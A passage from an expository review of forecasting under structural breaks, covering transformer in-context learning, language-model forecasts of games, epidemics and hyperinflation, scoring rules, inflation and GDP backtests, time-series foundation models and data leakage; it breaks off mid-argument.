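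Sprangers and colleagues work at Nixtla, the company that makes the library, and they describe these results as expected. They tested one kind of series, one size of jump and one small network. For methods this simple, an evaluator who knows what stretch of history each method uses can predict how long a break will make its forecasts worse. A large pretrained network may have learned to use its history in many different ways, so the evaluator would have to test it.

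### Whether a network can learn to discard old data

Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many time-series foundation models, can adapt to examples in their input without changing their weights. This ability is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a transformer can use this ability to recognise a break and stop relying on older data.

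They consider an outcome that depends linearly on some inputs, with one set of coefficients up to an unknown date and another set afterwards. If the noise and the coefficients follow known normal distributions, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is an average over the possible dates:

ŷ = Σ αₖmₖ

Here mₖ is the forecast from a regression fitted only to the data since date k, and αₖ is the probability, given the data so far, that the break happened at k. The owner of the cold-drinks shop could use this method if she suspected that a rival had opened nearby but didn't know when.

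Dudley and colleagues prove that, for bounded data with a single break, a transformer can produce forecasts arbitrarily close to this average. They prove it by constructing the transformer. Its first layer computes running totals of the quantities needed for a regression. The second subtracts the totals up to each candidate break date from the current totals, leaving the totals for the data since then. Later layers use these to compute the forecasts mₖ and the weights αₖ. The number of attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier positions, grows with the number of candidate dates. If the input reveals the break date, a small fixed number of heads is enough.

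The theorem doesn't show that training would produce such a network. Dudley and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on sequences of 30 observations in which the break came somewhere between the 10th and the 20th. They tested them on 5,000 sequences with a break after the 12th:

- Transformers without the date made errors at the break almost ten times as large as their errors at the start of a sequence, when they had no data at all. They needed several more observations to recover.
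- A transformer that received the date one step late made one such error and then caught up.
- A transformer that knew the date in advance avoided the large error. It still had to start again from nothing, because it had no data from the new regime.

Transformers that weren't given the date of the break were also less accurate before it, because their forecasts had to allow for a break at any moment. In each case, the trained network came close to the best possible forecast given its information. In a variant where the new coefficients were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed, a network given the date learned to reuse the old data instead of discarding it. Results were similar for sequences in which each state depended on the previous one.

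Every training sequence contained exactly one break, of the same kind and in the same date range as in the test. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to handle a kind of break it was trained on. A foundation model trained mostly on stable series may not have learned to do this.

Dudley and colleagues also tested a pretrained model on Thai records of infectious diseases from 1980 to 2021, around changes in government policy. Adding each observation's distance from the policy change to the input reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. After the change, the advantage faded as new data arrived. Every version of the model, including the one without the distance, also received an indicator of whether the policy should push cases up or down, so the 25% is the benefit of knowing a shift's timing when its direction is already known. Adding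 the distance to the nearest Federal Reserve announcement also reduced the average error in daily forecasts of the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500.

### Language models in a simulated strategy game

Unlike policy announcements, most breaks don't come with a date, so a forecaster looking months ahead has to allow for the possibility of a break. Merrill, Lee and Karger tested how well language models do this and found that more capable models made worse forecasts on some kinds of data.

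The main test in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Computer players play a game to turn 60, and the software writes a report of several hundred lines on the state of each civilisation and its history. A language model reads the report and forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities at seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. The software then continues the game and scores the forecasts. Wars and conquests cause sudden reversals without anyone having to insert them. Nine models answered questions about facts in the report almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain the bad forecasts.

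Merrill and colleagues compared 29 models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard benchmarks. Their main statistic is the rank correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting performance. It is +1 if ranking the models by capability gives the same order as ranking them by forecasting performance, and −1 if it gives the reverse order.

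Under CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02 for the latter. Among the quantities that can collapse, it was −0.46 for the treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and +0.12 for the overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. The treasury lost more than 40% of its peak value in 91% of cases. The correlation for the other three quantities that can collapse was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

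The intervals come from resampling the models while keeping the questions fixed, so they account for the choice of models but not the choice of games. Lee and colleagues list only 11 games as the source of their 2,310 numerical questions, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

A strategy game has too many moving parts to show what causes the reversal. Merrill and colleagues therefore simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population of size N into susceptible people S, infected people I and recovered people. Each day,

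new infections = β × S × I / N

At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention lowered the transmission rate β by 30% to 70%. The language models received the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they also forecast series that grew in a straight line before a sudden drop.

The table shows these correlations alongside those for real data. Each row covers 27 to 30 models, except the row for historical influenza data, which covers seven.

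| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with CRPS performance | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 30 to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth, temporary drop | Up to 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Straight-line growth, permanent drop | Up to 210 days | +0.70 | p < 0.0001 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
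| House prices, 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| US measles, 1928–62 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| US measles, 1928–62 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | All horizons | +0.14 | p = 0.50 |
| US influenza, severe years 1919–51 | All horizons | +0.22 | p = 0.64 |

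Merrill and colleagues conclude that the reversal needs both faster-than-linear growth and a change of regime. The linear series support part of this, because they show that a sudden drop alone doesn't put capable models at a disadvantage. (Other parts of the paper give +0.52 for the temporary drop or describe the result as null, but none gives a negative result.) More capable models also handled the permanent drop better, although it is a location shift, the most harmful kind of break in econometric theory. Influenza epidemics overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks, which would explain why the reversal didn't appear for influenza.

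The study has no series in which exponential growth continues, so it doesn't establish that a break is necessary, and some of its data may not contain one. In the simulated epidemics, growth eventually stops without any intervention because susceptible people run out. If each infected person initially infects four others, a 30% cut in transmission still leaves 2.8, and cases keep rising until the number of susceptible people has fallen far enough. Before the vaccine, measles epidemics rose and fell in the same way year after year. The process was stable, but the models received only 12 weeks of history, which covered only the rising phase. These experiments test whether a forecaster expects rapid growth to end, which matters in a crisis but is a different question from whether it can cope with a lasting change in the data-generating process.

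### How the upper quantile worsens CRPS and improves the Brier score

Merrill and colleagues calculated the pinball loss separately for each of the five quantiles the models stated. For quantities that can collapse, the correlation with capability at the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns, while at the 10% quantile it barely changed. In the measles data, the correlation at the 90% quantile fell from +0.63 at 2 weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. More capable models placed their upper quantiles higher, in line with continued growth, and left their lower quantiles roughly where they were.

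The capable models' upper quantiles were nevertheless better calibrated. In the game at 210 turns, 61% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantile, averaged over all models, and in the measles data at 16 weeks only 21% did. The upper quantiles were usually too low, but capable models came closer to the correct 90%. Their distributions were also wider, so they were not overconfident in the ordinary sense.

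CRPS penalised them because the pinball loss is very uneven for quantities that can grow exponentially. If an epidemic turns out to have 1,000 cases, a 90% quantile that is too low has a loss of at most 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, because no forecast is below zero. A 90% quantile of one million has a loss of 0.1 × 999,000 = 99,900. A few enormous overshoots can therefore outweigh hundreds of better forecasts. In the measles data, the average CRPS was about 400 cases for the Mistral models and more than 100,000 for o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok.

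The Brier score has no such penalty. Suppose that half of all outbreaks end with 200 cases and half with 2,000. A cautious forecaster gives a 90% chance of 200 cases and a 10% chance of 2,000. A bold one gives a 50% chance of 200 and a 50% chance of 6,000. Their average scores, where lower is better, are:

| Score | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases" | 0.41 | 0.25 |
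| CRPS in cases | 738 | 1,450 |
| CRPS on the base-10 logarithm of cases | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The bold forecaster is right about how often outbreaks become large but wrong about how large they become. The Brier score measures only the first. CRPS calculated on case counts penalises the forecaster's extra 4,000 cases heavily, while CRPS calculated on a logarithmic scale penalises them much less.

The models' forecasts showed the same reversal. On the game's yes-or-no questions, the correlation between capability and performance under the Brier score was +0.45. Because these questions were separate from the quantile forecasts, Merrill and colleagues also converted the models' existing quantiles into yes-or-no forecasts, using the median outcome as the threshold. For the quantities that can collapse, the converted forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score, while the original quantiles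 gave −0.51 under CRPS. Someone who chooses a model based on a contest that uses the Brier score could therefore pick one that forecasts the size of a crisis badly.

Merrill and colleagues recommend using CRPS or calculating the Brier score at many thresholds in the upper tail. Their results suggest that these thresholds would have to be very high. For measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, which ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. CRPS covers every threshold, so most of the capable models' losses must have come from thresholds above the 90th percentile, at case numbers that epidemics rarely or never reached.

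All the models badly underestimated the chance of a collapse, a failure that the emphasis on the upper tail can hide. Lee and colleagues report that by the last two dates, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantile. The more capable models were no worse than the others in this respect.

### What naming the data changed

The models had forecast the real series as bare numbers, so they might have done better if they had known what the numbers were. Merrill and colleagues repeated the tests with a description of the data:

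- For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.
- For house prices, the correlation rose by 0.86 and became positive.
- For measles it rose by 0.36 and for the simulated epidemics by 0.24, which weakened the reversal without removing it.
- For hyperinflation it didn't change.

The improvement for COVID-19 is hard to interpret because a model given the country and the date may reproduce what happened next from its training data. A test on measles avoids this problem because the added sentence identified the series only as one that tracked a communicable disease. With that sentence, the correlation among 23 models moved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. The knowledge that epidemics end seems to help most at the longest horizons.

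The models already knew about the crises in the hyperinflation test. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in each country at the time, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue weakened the correlation for house prices to −0.26, but left the correlations at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation.

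### Whether capability is the cause

More capable models are usually newer and trained differently, so a correlation across models can't show that capability itself makes forecasts worse. As a check, Merrill and colleagues adjusted for the company that made each model, and the correlation for the quantities that can collapse strengthened from −0.51 to −0.76. Among ten OpenAI models, it was −0.80. For the game as a whole, the correlation was −0.68 when they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families. The measles result was less secure. It stayed negative whichever company they left out, but weakened to −0.20 without the three Mistral models.

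They also ran a controlled comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open-weight models. They used the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. All four continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a drop. The table shows the median CRPS at 210 days.

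| Series and model size | Base version | Instruct version | Series on which the instruct version was over 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics, 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Straight lines, 70 billion | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Straight lines, 405 billion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

Larger size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the forecasts were worst with both, though there had been little difference at 16 days. Some continuations reached case counts that no epidemic could produce. Even after discarding the most extreme tenth of series at each end, the large instruct model's average CRPS was 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cases a day, more than four million times the world's population.

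This is the best evidence that scale and training contribute to the problem, but it covers a single family of models. The further training combined several methods, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the problem worse. The models here continued a string of numbers, whereas in the other experiments they stated quantiles.

Many modern models can reason at length before answering. Merrill and colleagues set this reasoning to the lowest available level in all the tests except the game. They argue that this made the reversal look smaller, because in the game the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default, compared with −0.42 among all models. But with only 11 models, −0.56 isn't statistically significant. When they turned on extended reasoning for three of the most capable models in a smaller measles test, the correlations for the whole group changed by less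 than 0.03 at the long horizons. More reasoning didn't remove the reversal in the cases they tried, but nobody has rerun the full set with extended reasoning.

Because of the choice of data, the results also don't show how often capable models would do worse in ordinary use. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had ended in each of them. This is a form of the forecaster's dilemma, since a sample of reversals favours any forecaster who habitually expects them. They didn't select the measles seasons by severity, which makes that test fairer, but growth ended in those seasons too. In a sample where rapid growth sometimes continued, high upper quantiles would sometimes have been right.

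### Scoring growth on a logarithmic scale

The reversal may also depend on measuring absolute errors in case counts or prices. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows why this treats high and low forecasts differently. If a forecaster misjudges an epidemic's daily growth rate by ε, then after t days an overestimate causes an absolute error e^(εt) times as large as an equal underestimate. For a misjudgement of one percentage point, the ratio is 1.8 after 60 days and 8.2 after 210.

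If the evaluator takes logarithms of both forecast and outcome before scoring, the error becomes

|log ŷ − log y| = t × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|

which is the same in both directions. The score is still proper, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the values. Large countries and severe outbreaks also stop dominating the average. Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub in this way and found that the ranking of models changed. Logarithmic scores penalised models less for missing the downturn after a peak and more for missing the start of a rise.

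Missing downturns hurt the capable models' scores in Merrill and colleagues' study, so logarithmic scoring might weaken or remove the reversal, but they don't report it for their main comparison. For hyperinflation, they divided the scores by the size of each series, which stops large series from dominating but still penalises overshoots more than undershoots. In the Llama comparison, they repeated a test on the logarithm of each series' CRPS and still found that model size and further training compounded each other. Taking the logarithm reduces the influence of a few extreme series, but each CRPS was still measured in cases rather than on a log scale.

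Neither scale is right for every purpose. A hospital needs to know how many patients will arrive, so an error of 5,000 patients matters more than an error of 50, even if both are 20% of the total. But once a forecast exceeds the whole population, making it a thousand times larger doesn't make anyone's decision worse, while the average CRPS becomes about a thousand times worse. An evaluator could report scores on both scales, along with the share of forecasts that are impossible. If a model does badly only because of impossible forecasts, a simple upper limit on its forecasts might fix the problem.

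### Newer models and paired games

Nobody appears to have repeated Merrill and colleagues' study on newer models. The closest comparison is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same strategy game to test 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning switched on. The models stated the same five quantiles, for horizons of 60 to 300 turns. More capable models tended to forecast quantities better; the published scores give a rank correlation of +0.84 between general capability and this skill.

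This doesn't refute the earlier result, because several things changed at once. Li and colleagues took logarithms of the treasury and population before scoring and capped how badly a model could score on each group of quantities in each game, both of which limit the penalty for a huge overshoot. They also modified the game to make wars easier to end, gave the models reports from three different turns, and used 475 game worlds. Rescoring the original forecasts on a logarithmic scale would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

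Their benchmark also includes paired games, which extend the matched-series approach to a whole simulated world. The software copies a saved game, changes one thing in the copy, such as a civilisation's treasury or aggressiveness, and plays both versions forward. The pairs are less closely matched than those in SynForecast, because an edit can alter the random numbers that follow. Li and colleagues therefore added placebo edits that should have little or no effect.

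The models were given the edit and had to forecast its consequences. Most predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but they were poor at predicting its size. On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0, nine of the 11 models scored below −0.3 in the standard games. Their forecasts often changed as much in response to placebo edits as to real ones. The best of the 11, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, slightly worse than a forecast of no effect.

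## Backtests through past economic breaks

A backtest runs a forecaster on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. Unlike a simulation, it can test the forecaster on a break that nobody designed. But each crisis happened only once, and whoever builds the test already knows how it ended.

### UK output and unemployment after 2008

Castle and colleagues fitted models to UK data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast annual output growth one quarter ahead for the 14 quarters from early 2008 to mid-2011. Output fell by about 6% in the 2008–09 recession. Their vector autoregression, which combined growth with inflation and the interest rate, covers only 13 quarters because the inflation data ended earlier. The table gives errors in percentage points.

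| Method | Average overprediction | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| The same model, differenced | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| Autoregression | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| The same model with intercept correction | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Latest growth rate repeated | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Average of 12 methods | 0.44 | 1.16 |

Differencing or correcting the standard models removed nearly all their bias. The robust versions were also no noisier over these quarters, although in theory they should have been. The vector autoregression's errors had a standard deviation of 1.63 points, against 1.14 for the differenced version. This is probably because growth fell for several quarters and then recovered, rather than changing in a single jump. The standard model's errors therefore came in runs, and a correction based on the latest error removed much of each run.

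Repeating the latest growth rate also removed the bias, but its root mean squared error was almost as large as the uncorrected autoregression's. The estimated coefficients were therefore still useful once the model stopped returning to its old mean. Adding terms for earlier shifts and outliers helped less reliably. When Castle and colleagues did this, the autoregression's error fell to 1.38, but the vector autoregression's rose to 2.62.

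The test was slightly easier than real forecasting. Castle and colleagues used output figures published in July 2011, so that changes in how statisticians measure output would not look like breaks. A forecaster in 2009 had only preliminary figures, and robust methods are vulnerable to errors in the latest figure.

For UK unemployment, the robust versions did worse. Castle and colleagues fitted models to data from 1865 to 2008 and made one forecast for each year from 2009 to 2014. The table shows the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

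| Model | Standard | Differenced or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Vector autoregression with terms for past shifts | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| Equilibrium-correcting model | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| Equilibrium-correcting model with terms for past shifts | 0.93 | 1.29 |

UK unemployment rose surprisingly little in 2008–09. Output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose from 5.5% to only 8%, whereas a 2% fall in output in the early 1990s had raised it from 7% to 10%. The models forecast unemployment from the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate. Growth collapsed, but the Bank of England cut interest rates at the same time, so the two shifts roughly cancelled and mean unemployment stayed at about the level the models implied. A model that used growth alone forecast a large rise that did not happen.

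The same recession therefore caused a location shift in one series but not the other. Six forecasts are weak evidence, and the robust versions did noticeably worse in 2010 in particular. But the theory predicts this pattern, and Castle and colleagues found that robust methods forecast better in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment itself shifted. Someone who knew in 2009 that a crisis was under way still couldn't have inferred from that which version of a model to use for a given series.

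### The inflation forecasts for 2021

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) uses a harder test than the UK forecasters faced, because they received a new outcome every quarter. In this test, a forecaster uses only data up to December 2020 to predict US inflation for all 12 months of 2021. Monthly inflation that year averaged 6.93% at an annual rate.

Official and survey forecasts came nowhere near that figure, even though their authors could revise them during the year:

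| Source | First forecast in 2021 | Average of the year's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Blue Chip survey of forecasters | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Cleveland Fed's daily estimate | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Firms' expectations for their own unit costs | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The table overstates some of the misses because the sources weren't all forecasting the same thing, as Stevanović acknowledges. Federal Reserve policymakers forecast a different price index, which rose by about 6%. The Blue Chip forecasters still predicted 4.6% in December, when most of the year's data were out, and they barely disagreed with each other. That makes sense if they were forecasting the rise in average prices from 2020 to 2021, which was 4.7%. Even by that measure, their January forecast was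 less than half the actual rise.

Statistical models did no better. Stevanović's benchmark is an autoregression with one extra term for the previous month's surprise:

yₜ = α + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

The first model, fitted to data from 1960 to 2020, forecast inflation of 3.52%. A model that switches between a low-inflation and a high-inflation regime forecast 3.29%. A third model, whose coefficients drift over time, forecast 1.73% because the low inflation of 2020 lowered its estimate of future inflation. Five machine-learning methods, including a neural network, were trained on about 128 economic series and forecast 3.00% on average.

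Stevanović then borrowed information from the 1970s in four ways:

| Adjustment to the benchmark | Forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Add the errors the model would have made from February 1978 to January 1979 | 6.83% |
| Add the average error over 96 starting dates from 1973 to 1980 | 5.00% |
| Refit the model to 1973–80 only | 6.19% |
| Refit it with more weight on months when oil prices changed as they did in December 2020 | 7.82% |

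The first two are intercept corrections that use errors from more than 40 years ago instead of the latest ones. This lets the forecaster correct for a shift before there is any data on it.

The annual figure of 6.83% makes the corrected forecast look more accurate than it was, because its monthly errors happened to cancel over the year. Its monthly predictions missed by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for the benchmark. It predicted 8.3% for August, when inflation was 3.4%, and 4.7% for October, when inflation was 11.5%. The model refitted to 1973–80 had a less accurate annual figure but smaller monthly errors, averaging 2.1 points.

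### Sample composition and model form

Stevanović argues that the models failed because of the data they learned from, and that their mathematical form mattered much less. If a sample contains T_N months of stable inflation and T_C months of high inflation, the estimated constant is roughly a weighted average:

α̂ ≈ (T_N / T)α_N + (T_C / T)α_C

The years 1973–80 supply only 96 of the 732 months from 1960 to 2020, or 13%, so calm months dominate the sample. Refitting the benchmark to those eight years raises α from 0.49 to 0.83 and ρ from 0.86 to 0.90, which together raise the model's long-run mean from 3.5% to 8.3%. In Clements and Hendry's terms, changing the sample works as a location shift that the forecaster makes in advance.

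The evidence for the claim is that changing only the sample closed most of the gap, while changing only the form closed none of it. The result also held when Stevanović replaced the benchmark with three similar models. All four models forecast between 3.4% and 3.7% without adjustment, and between 6.2% and 8.7% when refitted to the 1970s.

This comparison is incomplete because Stevanović didn't refit the machine-learning models to the 1970s. The regime-switching model also suggests a different diagnosis. It had a suitable form and its sample included the 1970s, but at the end of 2020 it assigned almost no probability to the high-inflation regime because it had no information indicating that regime would return. Stevanović added that information by choosing the 1970s, so the method's success depends on whether a forecaster could have made that choice in time.

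### Whether anyone could have chosen the 1970s in time

Stevanović lists signs that were visible in December 2020: strained supply chains, a recovering oil price, and very loose monetary and fiscal policy. No other postwar US episode combined a supply shock with lasting inflation. The Korean War inflation spike was brief, and inflation fell after the 2008 financial crisis.

Some of the choices still depended on later knowledge. Stevanović measured supply-chain strain with an index that the New York Fed first published in January 2022. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to infer that strain from shipping costs and delivery times. Stevanović also chose 1978 as the source of errors because it resembled early 2021, which came after the supposed date of the forecast.

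The choice of dates within the 1970s greatly affects the forecast. Errors from starting dates between September 1977 and April 1979 give forecasts of 6% to 8% for 2021. Errors from 1974 and 1975 give negative forecasts, because inflation fell in the recession that followed the first oil shock. Refitting is more stable, with 34 of 56 possible periods giving forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. But the choice of software also affected the result. Two programs fitting the same model to the same eight years gave 6.19% and 7.69%.

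Stevanović also forecast 1979 from data up to 1978, using the first oil shock as the analogy. Actual inflation was 12.45%, while the benchmark forecast 8.00% and the intercept correction forecast 12.92%. The intercept correction's monthly forecasts again varied widely, from 4% to 26%. The version weighted by oil prices forecast 7.71%, worse than no adjustment, because oil prices weren't rising fast at the end of 1978. For each of eight other price indices in 2021, one of the adjusted forecasts came closest, but which one varied by index. For consumer prices excluding food and energy, which rose 5.3%, the oil-weighted version forecast only 2.2%.

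All these tests cover years in which inflation surged, so someone who always expects a repeat of the 1970s would pass them too, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A fair test would apply the same rule in every year that showed similar signs and count the false alarms. In 2009, for example, oil prices rebounded and monetary policy was extremely loose, but no surge in inflation followed.

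Household surveys raise the same difficulty. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0%, while those under 40 expected 3.0%. Stevanović attributes the difference to memories of the 1970s. Older respondents had also expected about half a point more than younger ones before 2020, when inflation was low, so their success in 2021 came partly from a habit of expecting higher inflation. That habit doesn't explain why the gap grew to nearly two points by mid-2021.

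Stevanović reports making the choice in May 2021, after living through the Yugoslav hyperinflation, and producing forecasts far above any others at the time. This is the best evidence that the choice was possible. Monthly inflation had already passed an annual rate of 6% by then. May was early enough for the choice to have been useful, but five months later than the backtest assumes.

### Foundation models in the pandemic

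Time-series foundation models could in principle make such analogies unaided, since their training data include many past crises. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) backtested three of these models (Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Nixtla's TimeGPT) on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of New Zealand's output growth. The table shows average absolute errors for the goods-producing industries, in percentage points of annual growth. ARIMA is a standard family of linear time-series models.

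| Method | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value repeated | 1.19 | 11.13 | 1.71 |
| ARIMA | 1.13 | 8.73 | 4.71 |
| TimeGPT | 1.02 | 9.50 | 3.85 |
| Chronos (small version) | 1.22 | 8.30 | 2.13 |
| Moirai (base version) | 0.30 | 2.73 | 0.57 |

Every method's error grew about seven- to ninefold during the pandemic. Moirai remained much more accurate than the others, but it had the same lead before the pandemic, and its error grew by roughly the same proportion as theirs.

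In this sector, Chronos and Moirai recovered faster than ARIMA, which fits Jetwiriyanon and colleagues' conclusion that foundation models recover faster than classical ones. But TimeGPT's errors in 2023–24 were still almost four times their earlier size, and the simplest method, repeating the latest value, recovered fastest. The researchers observed that the pretrained models overshot when the shock subsided and remained biased for some quarters afterwards. They suggest using intercept correction to fix this.

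They also describe the models' prediction intervals as too wide after the shock, but they give no coverage figures, which are scarce for foundation models in real crises. In a simulated break, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found that 80% intervals from Google's TimesFM-3 covered 83% to 89% of outcomes. Intervals from classical methods covered at least 97% and were about twice as wide, because the jump in the data had inflated their variance estimates. Intervals usually cover too few outcomes after a break, but they can cover too many when the history a model uses already includes the break.

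The closest evidence from a real break comes from classical models. In *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026) forecast how far ahead Airbnb customers booked during the pandemic. The 80% intervals from a model with a separate constant for the new period covered 66.1% of outcomes, while those from a model that treated the change as a gradual move towards a new level covered 79.6%. For the length of customers' stays, where the change partly reversed, the model with the separate constant was slightly closer to the target, at 83.0% against 85.7%. In both cases, the model that assumed the right shape for the break performed better.

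Even without a crisis, accurate forecasts don't guarantee reliable prediction intervals. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tests six foundation models on three datasets. On traffic counts from a Romanian road junction, 80% intervals from TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated for forecasts 10 seconds ahead, but for forecasts half an hour ahead they covered only about 7% and 24% of the actual values, respectively. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six percentage points of the 80% target throughout. The recording lasted only two hours, so it allowed very few of the longer forecasts, but the differences between models are too large to ignore.

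### How leakage distorts a backtest

Moirai may have led in New Zealand because it had memorised the test data. Before the pandemic, its errors were about a quarter of the other models', although Jetwiriyanon and colleagues note that elaborate models rarely do much better on this kind of series than repeating the latest value. Moirai also had a lower error than two of the Reserve Bank's own models, which draw on many other indicators, while Moirai used only past growth. The researchers acknowledge that the test data may have been in the models' training data, but the backtest can't show whether Moirai memorised it.

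Leakage occurs when a model gets information about the outcome from its training data or search tools. For economic data, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, distinguish temporal contamination, where the model has already seen the values it is supposed to forecast, from revision bias, where it has learned from revised figures that nobody had at the time. Revision bias can matter because statisticians revise early estimates of US output growth by more than one percentage point on average, at an annual rate.

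A model gains more from having memorized past outcomes in a crisis than in normal times. In the New Zealand data, a forecast that repeated the latest value missed by about one point in normal times and by 11 in the pandemic, so a model that remembered the outcomes would gain nearly ten times as much in the pandemic. Leakage therefore inflates a model's measured robustness to breaks more than its measured accuracy in normal times. Removing the test series from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the pandemic hit most countries in the same few months, and a model trained on Australia's 2020 output has seen something close to New Zealand's.

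The same doubt applies to two encouraging results from other researchers that Carriero and colleagues cite. In one study, Chronos-2 had its largest advantage over a Bayesian vector autoregression during crises. In the other, a model from the Bank for International Settlements correctly predicted that the 2021 inflation surge would last. According to Carriero and colleagues, neither study eliminates both forms of leakage.

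### New data and dated training

One remedy is to test models on data collected after their training. Michael and colleagues did this with the Romanian traffic counts and with electricity figures for Poland from 2024 and 2025. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) used two years of electricity readings from a single home. Three foundation models that had forecast simple artificial waves well made large errors on these readings. A network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained from scratch on the readings, had an average error of 4.28, compared with 4.49 for a 500-million-parameter version of TimesFM further trained on the same data.

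These tests avoid memorised answers, but they provide little evidence about breaks. One household's electricity use may just be hard to predict, and Karaouli and colleagues don't compare the models with a simple rule such as repeating the latest value. More importantly, nobody can collect new data on the 2008 crisis, so an evaluator who insists on fresh data has to wait for the next break.

The alternative is to retrain the model as if at an earlier date. Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST for this purpose. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series and no real data. For each forecast date, they then fitted standard econometric models to the figures available on that date, generated more artificial series from those models, and trained MACROCAST further on those series. Each update takes nine minutes because the network has only one million parameters. The same procedure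 would take too much computation with the largest foundation models.

In a backtest spanning four decades of US data, MACROCAST beat a simple autoregression in about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon. It also matched or beat Chronos-2, which is 120 times larger and may have been trained on some of the test data. A pretrained model can therefore be competitive without leakage. But the method doesn't remove the designers' own hindsight. People choosing in 2026 which artificial series to generate know about the breaks of 2008 and 2020, and they can prepare a model for similar ones without training it on any real data.

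To backtest language models the same way, evaluators would train a separate model for each test period, using only text published before it. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends strict publication cutoffs and a gap between the training and test periods. Most evaluators instead test a finished model on events after its stated training cutoff. This limits them to the last few months or years, which may not include a break.

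### Comparing personas

Stevanović tried to work around leakage without retraining the models. Stevanović asked Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to forecast inflation in 2021, although their training data described what happened. Each model answered in three roles: an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and one with no stated history. In every role, the models received the same data, as published in January, April, July or October 2021.

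Suppose that each forecast is the sum of what the role would lead a model to expect, μ, and a distortion from leakage, λ. The difference between the older and the younger economist is then

(μ_old + λ_old) − (μ_young + λ_young) = μ_old − μ_young, if λ_old = λ_young

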